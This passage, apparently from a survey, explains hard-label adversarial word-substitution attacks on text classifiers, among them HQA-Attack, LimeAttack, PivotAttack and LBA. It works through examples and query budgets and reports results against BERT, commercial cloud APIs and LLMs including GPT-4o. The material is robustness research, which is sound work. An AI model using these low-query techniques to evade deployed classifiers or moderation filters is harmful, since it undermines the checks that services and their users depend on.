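LeapAttack replaces the random directions with directions towards actual synonyms. In each round the attacker first restores original words, using HLGA's rule, to bring the text close to the decision boundary. At each position that is still changed, the attacker then samples k synonyms, five in the published tests, and queries the text with each one in turn. A synonym scores μ = +1 if the label stays wrong and −1 if it becomes correct. With dₗ as the vector from the current word to the l-th synonym, and μ̄ as the average score, the estimated gradient is

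g = 1/(k − 1) · Σ (μₗ − μ̄) dₗ.

If four of the five synonyms keep the label wrong, the average score is 0.6. Each of those four gets a weight of 0.1 and the fifth gets −0.4, so the estimated direction points mainly away from the synonym that failed. If all five produce the same label, every weight is zero, so the five queries give the attacker no direction and the word stays as it was.

To return to a real word, the attacker picks the synonym whose vector from the current word makes the smallest angle with g. This ignores distance. For example, if g points along (1, 0), the attacker picks a synonym at offset (1.5, 0.1) from the current word over one at (0.3, 0.1), because their cosines with g are 0.998 and 0.949, even though the first is nearly five times as far away.

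Unlike TextHoaxer's direction, LeapAttack's estimates how to push the victim model toward the wrong class, and its formula does not include similarity. The direction still improves similarity indirectly, because the attacker stops inserting new words into the original text once the label flips. Stronger replacements therefore leave more of the original in place.

Ye and colleagues counted the queries each attack needed against BERT before it stopped improving, a figure HLGA's own paper does not report. HLGA took 1,905 queries on MR and 10,004 on IMDB, while LeapAttack took 750 and 2,795. LeapAttack's texts were also more similar to the originals than HLGA's, at 68.0% against 64.8% on MR and 89.3% against 87.5% on IMDB. On all three entailment datasets, TextHoaxer's texts had higher similarity than LeapAttack's, but LeapAttack changed fewer words.

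Ye and colleagues also tested the attack with parts removed, using WordCNN as the victim model. On IMDB, similarity fell from 92.9% to 69.1% without the restoring step, but only to 89.1% when they kept that step and used a random synonym instead of the estimated one. On the short MR texts, the two changes reduced similarity by about the same amount, from 68.6% to 63.5% without the restoring step and to 62.2% with a random synonym.

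### SSPAttack: moving towards the original word

*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu et al., 2023) drops the direction vector and uses only distances between words. It also restores original words by HLGA's rule, then tries to replace each remaining substitute with one closer to the original word.

The attacker samples five synonyms of the original word, queries the classifier with each one, and picks an *anchor* that keeps the label wrong. The attacker then lists every synonym at least as close to the anchor as to the original word, on the theory that words near a successful replacement are likely to succeed too. The attacker tries these in order of closeness to the original word and takes the first that keeps the label wrong. Because the anchor is on the list, the search always finds a replacement, though in a bad case it may take dozens of queries.

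The attacker builds the next text from the original by inserting the new words one at a time until the label flips. The order matters because the label may flip before the attacker reaches the last positions, which then keep their original words. SSPAttack draws the order at random but favours positions where the current substitute is far from the original word.

### HQA-Attack step by step

HQA-Attack, by largely the same team, keeps this outline but changes the rule for restoring original words and again uses a direction between word vectors to choose replacements. The invented film review from the previous section illustrates both changes. After the random start, the review had six changed words and a similarity of 0.72.

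HQA-Attack ranks the remaining words again after each successful restoration and stops only when every restoration fails, whereas HLGA fixes the order of restoration in advance and stops at the first failure.

Suppose restoring "charming" or "funny" would give the highest similarity but always makes the label correct. The first pass tries both, then succeeds with "clever". Restoring "clever" moves "young" ahead of "strong" in the ranking, so the second pass restores "young" and the third restores "strong", each after retrying the two failures. The fourth pass fails on all three remaining words and ends the step. This takes 12 queries, compared with 10 under HLGA's rule, and here produces the same text, with "quaint", "comical" and "tale" still in place and a similarity of 0.83. The extra queries help when an early failure would have stopped HLGA, or when one restoration changes the value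 of the next.

The attacker then picks a random order for the three changed positions. The probability that position i comes first is proportional to 2 − dᵢ, where dᵢ is one minus the cosine similarity between the original word and its substitute. For example, dᵢ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give probabilities of 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2%. This rule slightly favors close substitutes, the reverse of SSPAttack's preference. Neither paper tests whether the preference matters.

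Suppose the attacker starts with the position of "charming". It samples r synonyms and tests each one in the text. The *transition word* is the one that gives the highest similarity among those that keep the label wrong. Suppose this is "pretty", with a similarity of 0.80. HQA-Attack accepts it even though the current text has a higher similarity, 0.83. HLGA's mutation rejects every change that lowers similarity, so HQA-Attack can continue from some texts where HLGA would get stuck.

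Next the attacker samples k synonyms of the transition word and computes the similarity of the text with each. Three are enough to show the calculation:

| Neighbour of "pretty" | Similarity of the text | Difference from 0.80 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely" | 0.86 | +0.06 | 0.67 |
| "handsome" | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| "beautiful" | 0.81 | +0.01 | 0.11 |

Each weight is the difference divided by the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.09. The direction u is the weighted sum of the vectors from "pretty" to its neighbours, so it points strongly towards "lovely", slightly towards "beautiful" and away from "handsome". If the vectors to these three words are (0.4, 0.2), (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.3), in that order, then u is about (0.36, 0.02).

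The replacement must come from the synonym set of "charming", so the attacker compares u with the vectors from "pretty" to the words in that set. Suppose these vectors are (0.5, 0.1) for "cute", (0.3, −0.2) for "pleasant" and (0.1, 0.6) for "delightful". Their cosines with u are 0.99, 0.80 and 0.23. The attacker queries the classifier with "cute" first, keeps it if the label stays wrong, and otherwise tries "pleasant".

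After treating the other positions in the same way, the attacker returns to the original text and inserts the new words until the label flips. If inserting all the new words doesn't flip it, the attacker brings back the old substitutes one by one. The attacker repeats the whole procedure and keeps the best text found in any round.

The first round on this review has the following costs, with r and k both at the published value of five:

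| Step | Similarity computations | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring original words | 18 | 12 |
| Ordering the three positions | 0 | 0 |
| Finding transition words | 15 | up to 15 |
| Estimating directions | 15 | 0 |
| Choosing aligned synonyms | 0 | 3 to 150 |
| Rebuilding the text | 0 to 3 | 1 to 6 |

HQA-Attack needs no queries to compute the direction because it depends only on similarity. LeapAttack's direction depends on labels, so computing it would take 15 queries for the same three positions. HQA-Attack uses most of its queries on the aligned synonyms, since the attacker may have to test every one on the list. If the first choice always works, a later round takes about 24 queries, and a budget of 1,000 queries allows about 40 rounds.

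A poor random start still limits LeapAttack, SSPAttack and HQA-Attack, because they only revise positions that the start changed. *LimeAttack* (2023) criticises earlier two-stage attacks for this and searches from the original text instead. *Efficient hard-label adversarial attacks against natural language processing models* (Qiu, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an attention mechanism to make a better start, then searches for synonyms by clusters of meaning and a "semantic gradient". *HyGloadAttack* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a hybrid optimisation method for hard-label attacks.

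### HQA-Attack's results

Liu and colleagues compared HQA-Attack with HLGA, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack on eight datasets, using 1,000 texts from each and at most 1,000 queries per text. The table shows similarity for attacks on BERT, with the share of words changed in brackets. "Mismatched" is a second test set from MultiNLI.

| Dataset | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 67.3% (11.9%) | 61.6% (14.6%) | 74.2% (11.1%) |
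| AG News | 63.2% (15.8%) | 62.6% (16.1%) | 73.8% (11.0%) |
| Yahoo Answers | 70.2% (6.8%) | 66.7% (7.4%) | 76.4% (5.6%) |
| Yelp | 73.8% (9.6%) | 72.7% (9.9%) | 81.9% (6.8%) |
| IMDB | 84.7% (5.2%) | 84.0% (5.0%) | 89.2% (3.6%) |
| SNLI | 38.7% (16.6%) | 35.0% (19.9%) | 54.2% (16.0%) |
| MultiNLI | 52.9% (12.7%) | 49.1% (15.7%) | 64.7% (12.1%) |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 54.4% (12.5%) | 50.2% (15.1%) | 65.4% (11.5%) |

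HQA-Attack did best on every dataset, and its advantage in similarity was largest on SNLI, at 15.5 points. It also did best at every smaller budget that Liu and colleagues tried. Results were similar on WordCNN and WordLSTM. They were also similar on two newer language models, T5 and DeBERTa, except on Yahoo Answers, where HQA-Attack still had the highest similarity but changed more words than TextHoaxer (10.4% against 7.7% on T5, and 10.1% against 9.4% on DeBERTa).

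The LeapAttack column may be unreliable. Ye and colleagues report that LeapAttack reached 68.0% similarity on MR after 750 queries, with 10.4% of words changed. When Liu and colleagues reran it on the same victim model, it reached only 61.6% after 1,000 queries, with 14.6% changed. Using Ye and colleagues' figures, HQA-Attack's lead in similarity on MR is 6.2 points instead of 12.6, and LeapAttack changes fewer words than HQA-Attack. The two teams may have counted queries differently, but this can't be confirmed from either paper.

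For the commercial test, Liu and colleagues took 100 MR reviews of at least 20 words and allowed 350 queries each.

| Service | Attack | Similarity | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | TextHoaxer | 76.1% | 7.179% | 253 |
| Google Cloud | LeapAttack | 73.2% | 10.699% | 295 |
| Google Cloud | HQA-Attack | 81.8% | 7.117% | 244 |
| Alibaba Cloud | TextHoaxer | 78.3% | 6.190% | 261 |
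| Alibaba Cloud | LeapAttack | 77.7% | 7.198% | 285 |
| Alibaba Cloud | HQA-Attack | 83.4% | 6.183% | 255 |

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing. The gains in similarity over TextHoaxer are substantial, at 5.7 and 5.1 points, but the differences in the percentage of words changed are negligible. Changing one more word in a 20-word review adds 5 points to that review's percentage and 0.05 points to the average over 100 reviews. The gap of 0.062 points on Google's service is therefore about one word in the whole test, and the gap on Alibaba's is smaller still.

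Liu and colleagues had earlier tested SSPAttack on the same services with 750 queries. It reached 80.3% similarity on Google and 84.1% on Alibaba, while TextHoaxer scored 74.8% and 77.7%. TextHoaxer scored higher in the later test with fewer than half as many queries, so differences of about a point between tests of this size are evidently noise.

In the previous section's human test, ten volunteers gave the original label to 87.4% of HQA-Attack's MR texts and 88.6% of its IMDB texts. TextHoaxer came second, with 84.8% and 85.4%. Each attack supplied only 50 texts per dataset, so one text accounts for two percentage points. Better search can't fix bad synonym sets. For example, HQA-Attack changed "children" to "enfants" in a news item about gene therapy, and LeapAttack changed "day" to "jours" in a sports report.

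### Does the direction explain the gain?

Liu and colleagues ran two tests on WordCNN that help answer this. In the first, they removed parts of HQA-Attack. The version "without restoring" never puts original words back, and the version with "random synonyms" picks any synonym that keeps the label wrong, without using a transition word or a direction. In the second, they used the new restoring rule in LeapAttack and changed nothing else. The table shows similarity.

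| Dataset | LeapAttack | LeapAttack with new restoring | HQA-Attack without restoring | HQA-Attack with random synonyms | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 63.2% | 65.3% | 74.4% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| AG News | 72.0% | 74.8% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| Yahoo Answers | 74.3% | 74.6% | 73.1% | 79.7% | 82.4% |
| Yelp | 80.1% | 81.5% | 71.6% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
| IMDB | 89.7% | 90.8% | 72.9% | 92.2% | 93.1% |

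Restoring original words is essential on long texts. Without it, similarity on IMDB falls by 20 points and the share of words changed rises from 3.3% to 17.2%. But every attack in this comparison restores words in some way, so restoration doesn't explain why HQA-Attack beats the others. The relevant change is the new rule, which adds 0.3 to 2.8 points in LeapAttack.

Choosing synonyms with the method rather than at random adds between 0.9 and 3.4 points. The direction accounts for only part of that gain, since the random version also lacks the transition word. Raising k from 5 to 15, which should give a better estimate of the direction, changed similarity by at most 0.3 points on any of five datasets, which suggests that the direction's contribution is small.

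SSPAttack provides another check because it uses neither the direction nor the new restoring rule. Against BERT on the three entailment datasets, it reached 54.0%, 64.0% and 65.1% similarity, compared with 54.2%, 64.7% and 65.4% for HQA-Attack, and the shares of words the two attacks changed differed by at most 0.1 points. The SSPAttack paper doesn't state a query limit for these figures, but the limit probably matters little on such short texts, since HLGA's similarity on SNLI was 35.9% at 1,000 queries and 36.6% once it stopped improving. Liu and colleagues did not include SSPAttack in the HQA-Attack comparison.

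The better restoring rule and the choice of synonyms leave much of the lead over LeapAttack unexplained. On MR, their separate gains add up to 3.0 points, while the lead is 11.9. Some of the rest may come from the weak LeapAttack rerun, and some from two features that SSPAttack and HQA-Attack share. Both query a replacement before accepting it, whereas LeapAttack takes the best-aligned synonym without checking it. Both also return to one of the last three or four texts when repeated attempts bring no improvement. Neither paper tests these features separately.

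Neither paper tries the simpler method of ranking all 50 synonyms by similarity and querying them in that order. A direction estimated from five neighbours only approximates that ranking, and mainly saves computation on the attacker's own machine. Exact ranking might still waste queries, because the synonyms that best preserve the meaning may also be the most likely to restore the correct label. Running both methods from the same starting points with the same query budget would show whether the direction is useful.

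## Attacking with a small query budget

Most of the comparisons so far allowed about 1,000 queries per text. More recent attacks try to succeed with 100 or fewer, which costs less and makes the attacker harder to notice. It also saves time on services that limit request rates. *LimeAttack* gives 200 calls a minute as a typical limit on Hugging Face's free interface, so 1,000 queries take five minutes and 100 take 30 seconds.

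What counts as a small budget depends on the length of the text. Guo and colleagues base their budgets on how many queries TextFooler needs on average, which is 110 for an MR sentence and 733 for an IMDB review. Their "tiny" budget is about half that, with 50 queries for MR and 400 for IMDB.

Many steps of the earlier attacks use too many queries for a small budget. A single HLGA mutation can take 51 queries, and testing each word of a 133-word Yelp review once takes more than 100. The attacker therefore needs to know early which words are worth changing. TextFooler's method of deleting one word at a time helps little in the hard-label setting, because a single deletion rarely changes the label, so nearly every word looks equally unimportant.

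### Fitting a linear model to labels

LimeAttack's solution is to hide several words at once. It uses LIME, a 2016 method for explaining a model's predictions, to fit a linear model to the victim model's behaviour around one input. This small surrogate is only meant to be accurate for variants of that text.

Suppose a review has three words that might matter, and the attacker queries three variants with some of them hidden. The labels are invented:

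| "charming" | "funny" | "clever" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | kept | positive |
| hidden | hidden | kept | negative |
| hidden | kept | hidden | positive |
| kept | hidden | hidden | positive |

The linear model is g = θ₀ + θ₁c + θ₂f + θ₃l, where c, f and l are 1 if "charming", "funny" and "clever" are present and 0 if not, and g should be 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The four labels give θ₀ = 0.5, θ₁ = 0.5, θ₂ = 0.5 and θ₃ = −0.5. The model correctly gives positive weights to "charming" and "funny". The label flips only when both are hidden, so deleting one word at a time would have missed them. The model also gives "clever" a negative weight because the only negative variant happened to contain it. Correcting that would require more variants.

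For a text of n words, LimeAttack queries n variants, so it has to fit n + 1 coefficients to n labels. Many models fit equally well, and a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients favours those with few important words. LIME also gives more weight to variants closer to the original, using the formula exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original. With the published σ of 25 and a cosine distance of at most 1, every weight lies between 0.998 and 1, so this step has almost no effect unless the code rescales the distances.

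More elaborate estimates don't help when labels are scarce. Against WordCNN on MR with 100 queries, the success rate was 49.9% with LIME, 50.1% with a decision tree and 49.7% with SHAP, another explanation method. With 2,000 queries, the decision tree and SHAP were about two percentage points ahead of LIME.

The attacker then goes through the words in order of importance, trying up to 50 synonyms for each. If any of the new texts flip the label, the attacker returns whichever of those is most similar to the original. Otherwise, a *beam search* carries about ten texts forward to the next word. A third of them are the most similar to the original, a third are the least similar, and the rest are chosen at random. The attack succeeded 39.3% of the time with this mixture against BERT on MR with 1,000 queries, compared with 35.8% when the attacker kept only the most similar texts.

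With 100 queries, the search barely reaches the second word. In a 20-word review, ranking the words takes 20 queries and testing the first word's synonyms takes up to 50. That can leave only 30 for the second word, which has about 500 candidates (ten texts with 50 synonyms each). *LimeAttack* also counts an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, so it can change only one word in a review of this length. At this budget, the success of a hard-label attack on a short text therefore depends mostly on choosing the right word to replace.

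The ranking helps with that choice. When *LimeAttack* replaced it with a random order, success against BERT fell from 39.3% to 30.1% on MR and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2, another set of film-review sentences. That test allowed 1,000 queries, however. With 100, LimeAttack's lead over the best of four earlier attacks on BERT was between 0.9 and 2.2 points on four classification datasets, and at most 0.8 points on three entailment datasets. Its texts were less similar to the originals, with a similarity of 94.8% on MR compared with about 97.1% for HLGA, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack. Human judges labelled 76.7% of its altered MR reviews correctly, compared with 81.2% of the unaltered ones.

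VIWHard, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, uses no queries to rank words. According to *OASIS*, the attacker trains a model on a local surrogate to recognise important words, a masked language model suggests replacements that fit the context, and a genetic algorithm combines them. This saves queries as long as the surrogate and the victim model rely on the same words.

### PivotAttack: which words hold the label in place

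Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, look for words that keep the label stable while everything else changes. For a set of words S, they define the *retention precision* as

p_S = E[1(f(x) = f(z))],

where z is the original text x with every word of S intact and other words hidden at random. In plain terms, p_S is the probability that the label survives if the attacker protects S. A *pivot set* is a smallest set whose retention precision is very likely to reach a threshold τ. In an MR example, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", protecting "great" is not quite enough, but protecting "great" and "character" is.

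The attacker can only estimate p_S from a limited number of masked variants, so the method uses confidence bounds. If a share p of N variants keep the label, the lower bound is the smallest q for which d(p, q) < log(1/δ)/N, where δ is the permitted chance of error and

d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose 20 variants all keep the label and δ is 0.05. Then p = 1 and d(p, q) reduces to log(1/q). The bound is the q that satisfies log(1/q) = log(20)/20 ≈ 0.15, which gives q = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86. If the true retention precision were 0.86, all 20 variants would keep the label about 5% of the time.

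PivotAttack first uses this bound in a check with no protected words. If random masking too rarely changes the label, the attacker skips the text. Otherwise, it builds the pivot set one word at a time, each time adding the word that gives the highest estimated retention precision.

To save queries, Liang and colleagues treat this choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. Each candidate set is a machine, and each play is one query on a masked variant, which wins if the label stays the same. Their algorithm, KL-LUCB, divides the candidates into those above and below the threshold. It then samples the candidate on each side whose position is most in doubt, which is the one with the lowest lower bound above the threshold and the one with the highest upper bound below it.

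Even so, separating two candidates takes many queries. Suppose the label stays the same in 9 of 10 maskings when "great" is protected and in 6 of 10 when "character" is. With δ = 0.05 and the simple bound above, the lower bound for "great" is 0.54 and the upper bound for "character" is 0.90, so 20 queries are not enough to tell which is better. An 18-word text starts with 18 such candidates, and PivotAttack allows the bandit search 80 of its 100 queries.

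The published settings (N = 5, δ = 0.85 and a tolerance ε of 0.9) keep the number of queries low by requiring very little certainty. The search stops once the bounds overlap by no more than ε, which is already true in the example. This formally guarantees only that the chosen set's retention precision is within 0.9 of the best with probability at least 0.15, which rules out almost nothing. For a Yelp review of 133 words, 80 queries is fewer than one per candidate, unless each masked variant counts for every word it keeps. In practice, the bandit search seems to produce a rough ranking of words from much the same kind of data that LimeAttack uses.

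### From holding a label to flipping it

Changing words that are sufficient to keep a label may not flip it. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains at least one of "charming", "funny" and "clever", and a review contains all three. Each word alone has a retention precision of 1, so the pivot set needs only one of them. But replacing that word leaves the other two, so the label stays positive.

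The inference works better when words depend on each other. In Liang and colleagues' example, "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack picks "hard" and "resist". The praise needs both words, and changing either could reverse the label. LimeAttack picks "even" and "it" from the same sentence. If changing the pivot set fails, as it may in texts with redundant words, PivotAttack moves on to the next-ranked words.

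Both this method and LimeAttack measure the effect of removing a word, which can differ from the effect of replacing it with a synonym, as the attack does. Removing "great" takes away the praise, but changing it to "terrific" may leave the classifier just as confident.

How often the inference works therefore has to be tested by experiment. Against WordLSTM with 100 queries, choosing the pivot set at random reduced PivotAttack's success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on MR. The selected words are better targets than random ones, but random choice still achieves more than 80% of the full attack's success rate on Yelp and about 90% on MR. The test also doesn't compare pivot words with words chosen because hiding them flips the label, a more direct way to find targets.

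Another part of the same experiment casts some doubt on PivotAttack's lead. The attack sets its limit on changed words by the formula

h = min(h_max, h_base + B_rm/L),

where B_rm is the number of queries left and L is the length of the text. In an 18-word text with nine queries left, the last term adds 0.5, so h_max is the effective limit almost until the end. Liang and colleagues give the base rate (10%) but neither h_max nor the limit for the rival attacks. With a fixed 10% limit, PivotAttack's success fell to 14.4% on Yelp and 47.2% on MR, just below the best rival on each dataset (14.5% and 48.3%). If the rivals did have a 10% limit, the looser rule could account for PivotAttack's whole lead in these two cases.

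### Comparing eight attacks at 100 queries

Liang and colleagues ran PivotAttack and seven rival attacks on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows PivotAttack's success rate, with the best rival's in brackets. Qwen2.5 here is a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. "Zero-shot" means that it classified texts from a prompt without training on the task.

| Victim model | Yelp | Yahoo Answers | MR | Amazon reviews | SST-2 |
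|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordLSTM | 16.8% (14.5%) | 42.3% (41.9%) | 50.6% (48.3%) | 18.6% (18.5%) | 37.8% (36.5%) |
| BERT | 9.7% (9.7%) | 39.7% (39.0%) | 47.5% (41.3%) | 15.5% (16.3%) | 30.6% (27.2%) |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 16.1% (14.1%) | 93.5% (93.1%) | 44.1% (43.1%) | 21.8% (23.7%) | 52.6% (49.6%) |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% (3.7%) | 46.2% (45.8%) | 32.1% (30.0%) | 6.5% (6.3%) | 29.6% (26.8%) |

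On Yelp with BERT, PivotAttack ties with HyGloadAttack but changes 1.0% of the words, compared with 2.1% for HyGloadAttack. Across the study's eight victim models, PivotAttack leads in 35 of 40 cases, ties in three and loses in two. It leads by less than one point in 16 of those 35 cases.

Margins that small could easily come from the choice of texts. With 1,000 texts and a success rate near 45%, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/1000), or about 1.6 points. If two attacks were tested on separate random samples of that size, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.2 points, and the gap would need to be roughly 4.4 points to be distinguished from sampling error.

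These attacks ran on the same texts, which makes the comparison more precise if they tend to succeed on the same ones. On MR with WordLSTM, PivotAttack leads LimeAttack by 2.3 points, or 23 texts. If 60 texts were fooled only by PivotAttack and 37 only by LimeAttack, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.0 point and the lead would be fairly convincing. If the counts were 150 and 127, it would be about 1.7 points and the lead could be chance. Liang and colleagues don't report these counts. They average over three runs, which reduces the randomness from the search but doesn't show how results would change with other texts. *LimeAttack*'s significance tests don't show this either, because they compare five random seeds.

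PivotAttack's consistency across the table suggests a real advantage, though the 40 cases are not independent because they share texts. The advantage is clearest on the short texts of MR and SST-2, which account for 11 of its 12 wins by more than two points. Its lead on long texts is usually negligible, even though Liang and colleagues argue that modelling interactions between words is crucial for them. The reason may be that 80 queries are too few to rank a hundred words or more.

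Success rates can differ much more between victim models than between attacks. With 100 queries, LimeAttack's success rate against BERT on MR is 29.2% in its own paper and 40.1% in Liang and colleagues' test. The four other attacks that appear in both papers also score 10 to 12 percentage points higher in the later one, which suggests that its BERT was easier to fool.

The 93.5% for zero-shot Qwen2.5 on Yahoo Answers is weak evidence for PivotAttack's strength, since all eight attacks exceed 82% there. The model was only 23.7% accurate before any attack, in a task with ten classes, and a classifier that weak may change its answer after almost any edit. The metric may also inflate the figure. *LimeAttack*'s formula divides the number of texts that end up misclassified by the total number of texts, and Liang and colleagues say they follow its metrics. Taken literally, the formula counts texts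 that the model already got wrong as successes. Those texts would make up 76.3% of the total for the zero-shot model and 36.0% for the fine-tuned one, so the attack would have added only 17.2 and 10.2 percentage points.

This reading is not certain, but if it is correct, no attack should score below the victim model's original error rate, and none in the study does. *OASIS* shares two authors with *PivotAttack* and counts only texts that the model first classified correctly. It reports 49.4% for LimeAttack on the same model and dataset with 1,000 queries, while Liang and colleagues report 92.7% with 100 queries.

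A further ablation gives PivotAttack 300 queries, but Liang and colleagues don't name the victim model. The attack reached 15.2% on Yelp and 49.8% on MR, below the 16.8% and 50.6% it reached against WordLSTM with 100 queries. The lower figures may reflect a different victim rather than harm from the extra queries. If extra queries never hurt, the victim can't have been WordLSTM, but it could have been BERT.

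In the same ablation, removing the preliminary check lowered success to 13.8% and 47.9%. The reported reason is that the attacker wasted queries on hopeless texts. But if each text has its own budget, giving up on one can't help another. Either the attack shares queries between texts, or abandoned texts are excluded from the success rate, or the check helps in some other way.

### LBA: sampling before querying

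LBA, the attack of Guo and colleagues, starts from a text that already fools the victim model and decides which changes are worth a query. It uses HLGA's random start and then proposes changes one at a time, replacing the word at a random changed position with a random synonym. Before querying the result, the attacker computes an acceptance rate

α = min(1, [π(x′) g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) g(x′ | x*)]),

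where x* is the current text and x′ the proposed one. The attacker draws a random number between 0 and β, and queries x′ only if α is larger. Everything in the formula comes from earlier labels or from software on the attacker's own machine, so a rejected candidate costs no query.

The *target function* π is the product of two scores. The quality score combines similarity (weighted 0.25), the reduction in changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10). (As printed, the perplexity term rises as the text becomes less fluent, which is presumably a mistake.) The "aggressiveness" score is proportional to e^f(j), where f(j) is the number of times changes at position j have produced a misclassified text. The function g is based on similarity to the original.

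Suppose the current text has quality 0.60, similarity 0.83 and a count of 1 for the position it last changed. These two proposals are invented:

| Proposal | Quality | Similarity | Count | Ratio | Chance of a query if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "comical" to "humorous" | 0.66 | 0.86 | 2 | 2.90 | 100% |
| "tale" to "yarn" | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.32 | 32% |

For "yarn", the ratio is the product of e⁻¹ for the lower count, 0.50/0.60 for quality and e^0.05 for the change in similarity, or about 0.32. The attacker would therefore discard about two out of three such proposals without querying the victim model, but would still test some because the scores may be misleading. If a queried text gets the wrong label, the attacker also tries to restore original words.

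The rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution when only relative probabilities are available. If the target is fixed and every state can be reached from every other, the samples eventually follow the target distribution. Guo and colleagues claim that LBA has the same guarantee because its changing target "naturally satisfies" the condition as data accumulate, but they don't prove it.

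The claim doesn't hold as stated. An adaptive sampler generally needs its changes to shrink over time, but LBA's may not, because its aggressiveness score uses raw counts. If one position has produced ten more misclassified texts than another, its score is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high, and the gap can keep growing. The target distribution then concentrates on a single position instead of stabilizing. LBA also picks positions and synonyms at random, so the function g is not the probability of proposing a text, and the formula would not give the right distribution even if the target were fixed.

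This matters little in practice, because no sampler would converge in 50 queries and the attacker only needs the best text found. LBA is better understood as a random search that filters its candidates, and the filter seems to select useful ones. In an ablation against BERT on MR, 28.8% of LBA's accepted candidates flipped the label, versus 21.8% with only the quality score. Guo and colleagues describe this test as using 100 queries, but the results for the full attack match those for 50.

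All the hard-label attacks in the study use the same random start, so they have the same success rate. The table shows the share of words changed in attacks on BERT under the tiny budget, with similarity in brackets. TextHoaxer was the best competing attack on every dataset.

| Dataset | Queries | Success of all attacks | TextHoaxer | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 21.6% (0.79) | 14.0% (0.85) |
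| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 25.4% (0.79) | 14.3% (0.85) |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 17.2% (0.86) | 8.2% (0.93) |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 14.1% (0.90) | 4.2% (0.97) |

LBA's lead is large here but shrinks as the budget grows. With 150 queries on MR, its similarity is 0.874, against 0.873 for HQA-Attack. On IMDB with 1,000 queries, LBA still changes far fewer words than any other attack when the victim model is BERT (3.7% against at least 8.8%), but only slightly fewer when the victim is WordCNN (1.9% against 2.4%).

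LBA's success rates can't be compared with those of PivotAttack or LimeAttack. LBA changes an average of 14.0% of words on MR, which is above *LimeAttack*'s limit of 10%, so many of its successes would not count under that limit. None of these papers compares LBA with PivotAttack directly.

Guo and colleagues also attacked three large language models with the tiny query budget. The table gives the success rate, which was the same for all the attacks, and the percentage of words LBA changed, with the lowest percentage among the other attacks in brackets.

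| Victim model | MR success | MR words changed | Yelp success | Yelp words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6% | 14.9% (21.0%) | 63.1% | 12.9% (27.9%) |
| Vicuna | 96.6% | 11.4% (14.8%) | 74.7% | 9.8% (23.0%) |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% (31.8%) | 50.7% | 22.3% (31.4%) |

LBA again needs the fewest changes, but it had to change about a fifth of the words to fool GPT-4o, or four in a 20-word review. The identifier that Guo and colleagues give for this model belongs to a small text-to-speech version, so it is unclear which model they attacked. Such changes can distort a text, as when LBA turned a restaurant's "top notch" service into "top buttocks" in an attack on LLaMA 2. In a test on BERT with 100 queries for MR and 700 for IMDB, ten volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of LBA's IMDB texts but only 70.4% of its MR texts. Both figures were the highest among the five attacks.

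### Running several attacks in turn

An attacker can also combine existing methods, since attacks that search differently fool the victim model on different texts. *OASIS* describes a search for the best sequence of three attacks from a pool of seven. Each attack starts from the original text and uses what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The sequence ends when one attack flips the label while changing at most 10% of the words and keeping a similarity of at least 0.9.

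The search runs once, on 100 MR texts with BERT as a local model. It uses a genetic algorithm that balances success against the number of changed words, and it selected HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. There are only 210 ordered sequences of three attacks, so the published settings of 30 sequences and ten generations could involve more evaluations than testing them all.

Against fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the sequence succeeded on 42.0% of SST-2 texts, compared with 37.5% for HQA-Attack alone. On Yahoo Answers the figures were 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference well within sampling error. A sequence of the three strongest individual attacks reached 40.1% on SST-2 and 49.5% on Yahoo Answers. According to *OASIS*, combining the strongest attacks adds little because they tend to succeed on the same texts.

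Overlap can't explain the 49.5%, though. That sequence also begins with HQA-Attack, and running two more attacks after it fails should not lower its success rate from 55.8%. HQA-Attack normally keeps improving a text until its queries run out, so the sequence probably stops it early to leave some for the next attack. *OASIS* gives no rule for dividing the budget between attacks, and that division may account for part of the difference between sequences.

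## Rewriting whole sentences

The attacks described so far replace individual words, so the altered text keeps the original's length and word order. They cannot move a clause to the front, turn a statement into a question or make a formal sentence chatty, yet a classifier may be sensitive to any of these changes. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) describe a program that rewrites sentences. A sentiment classifier correctly labels "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but mislabels the program's version, "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

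These two sentences differ at all nine word positions, a perturbation rate of 100%, although the only new word is "the". This rate is not a useful measure of a rewrite, so attackers measure how close the two whole sentences are. Depending on the attack, they use the distance between two hidden vectors, the probability that a translation system assigns to the paraphrase, a sentence encoder's similarity score or a language model's rating.

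It is also harder to preserve the original meaning when a program rewrites the whole sentence, because the program can drop a clause, lose a negation or add a claim anywhere in it. In a synonym attack, the attacker can inspect the list of possible replacements beforehand.

### Searching around a hidden vector

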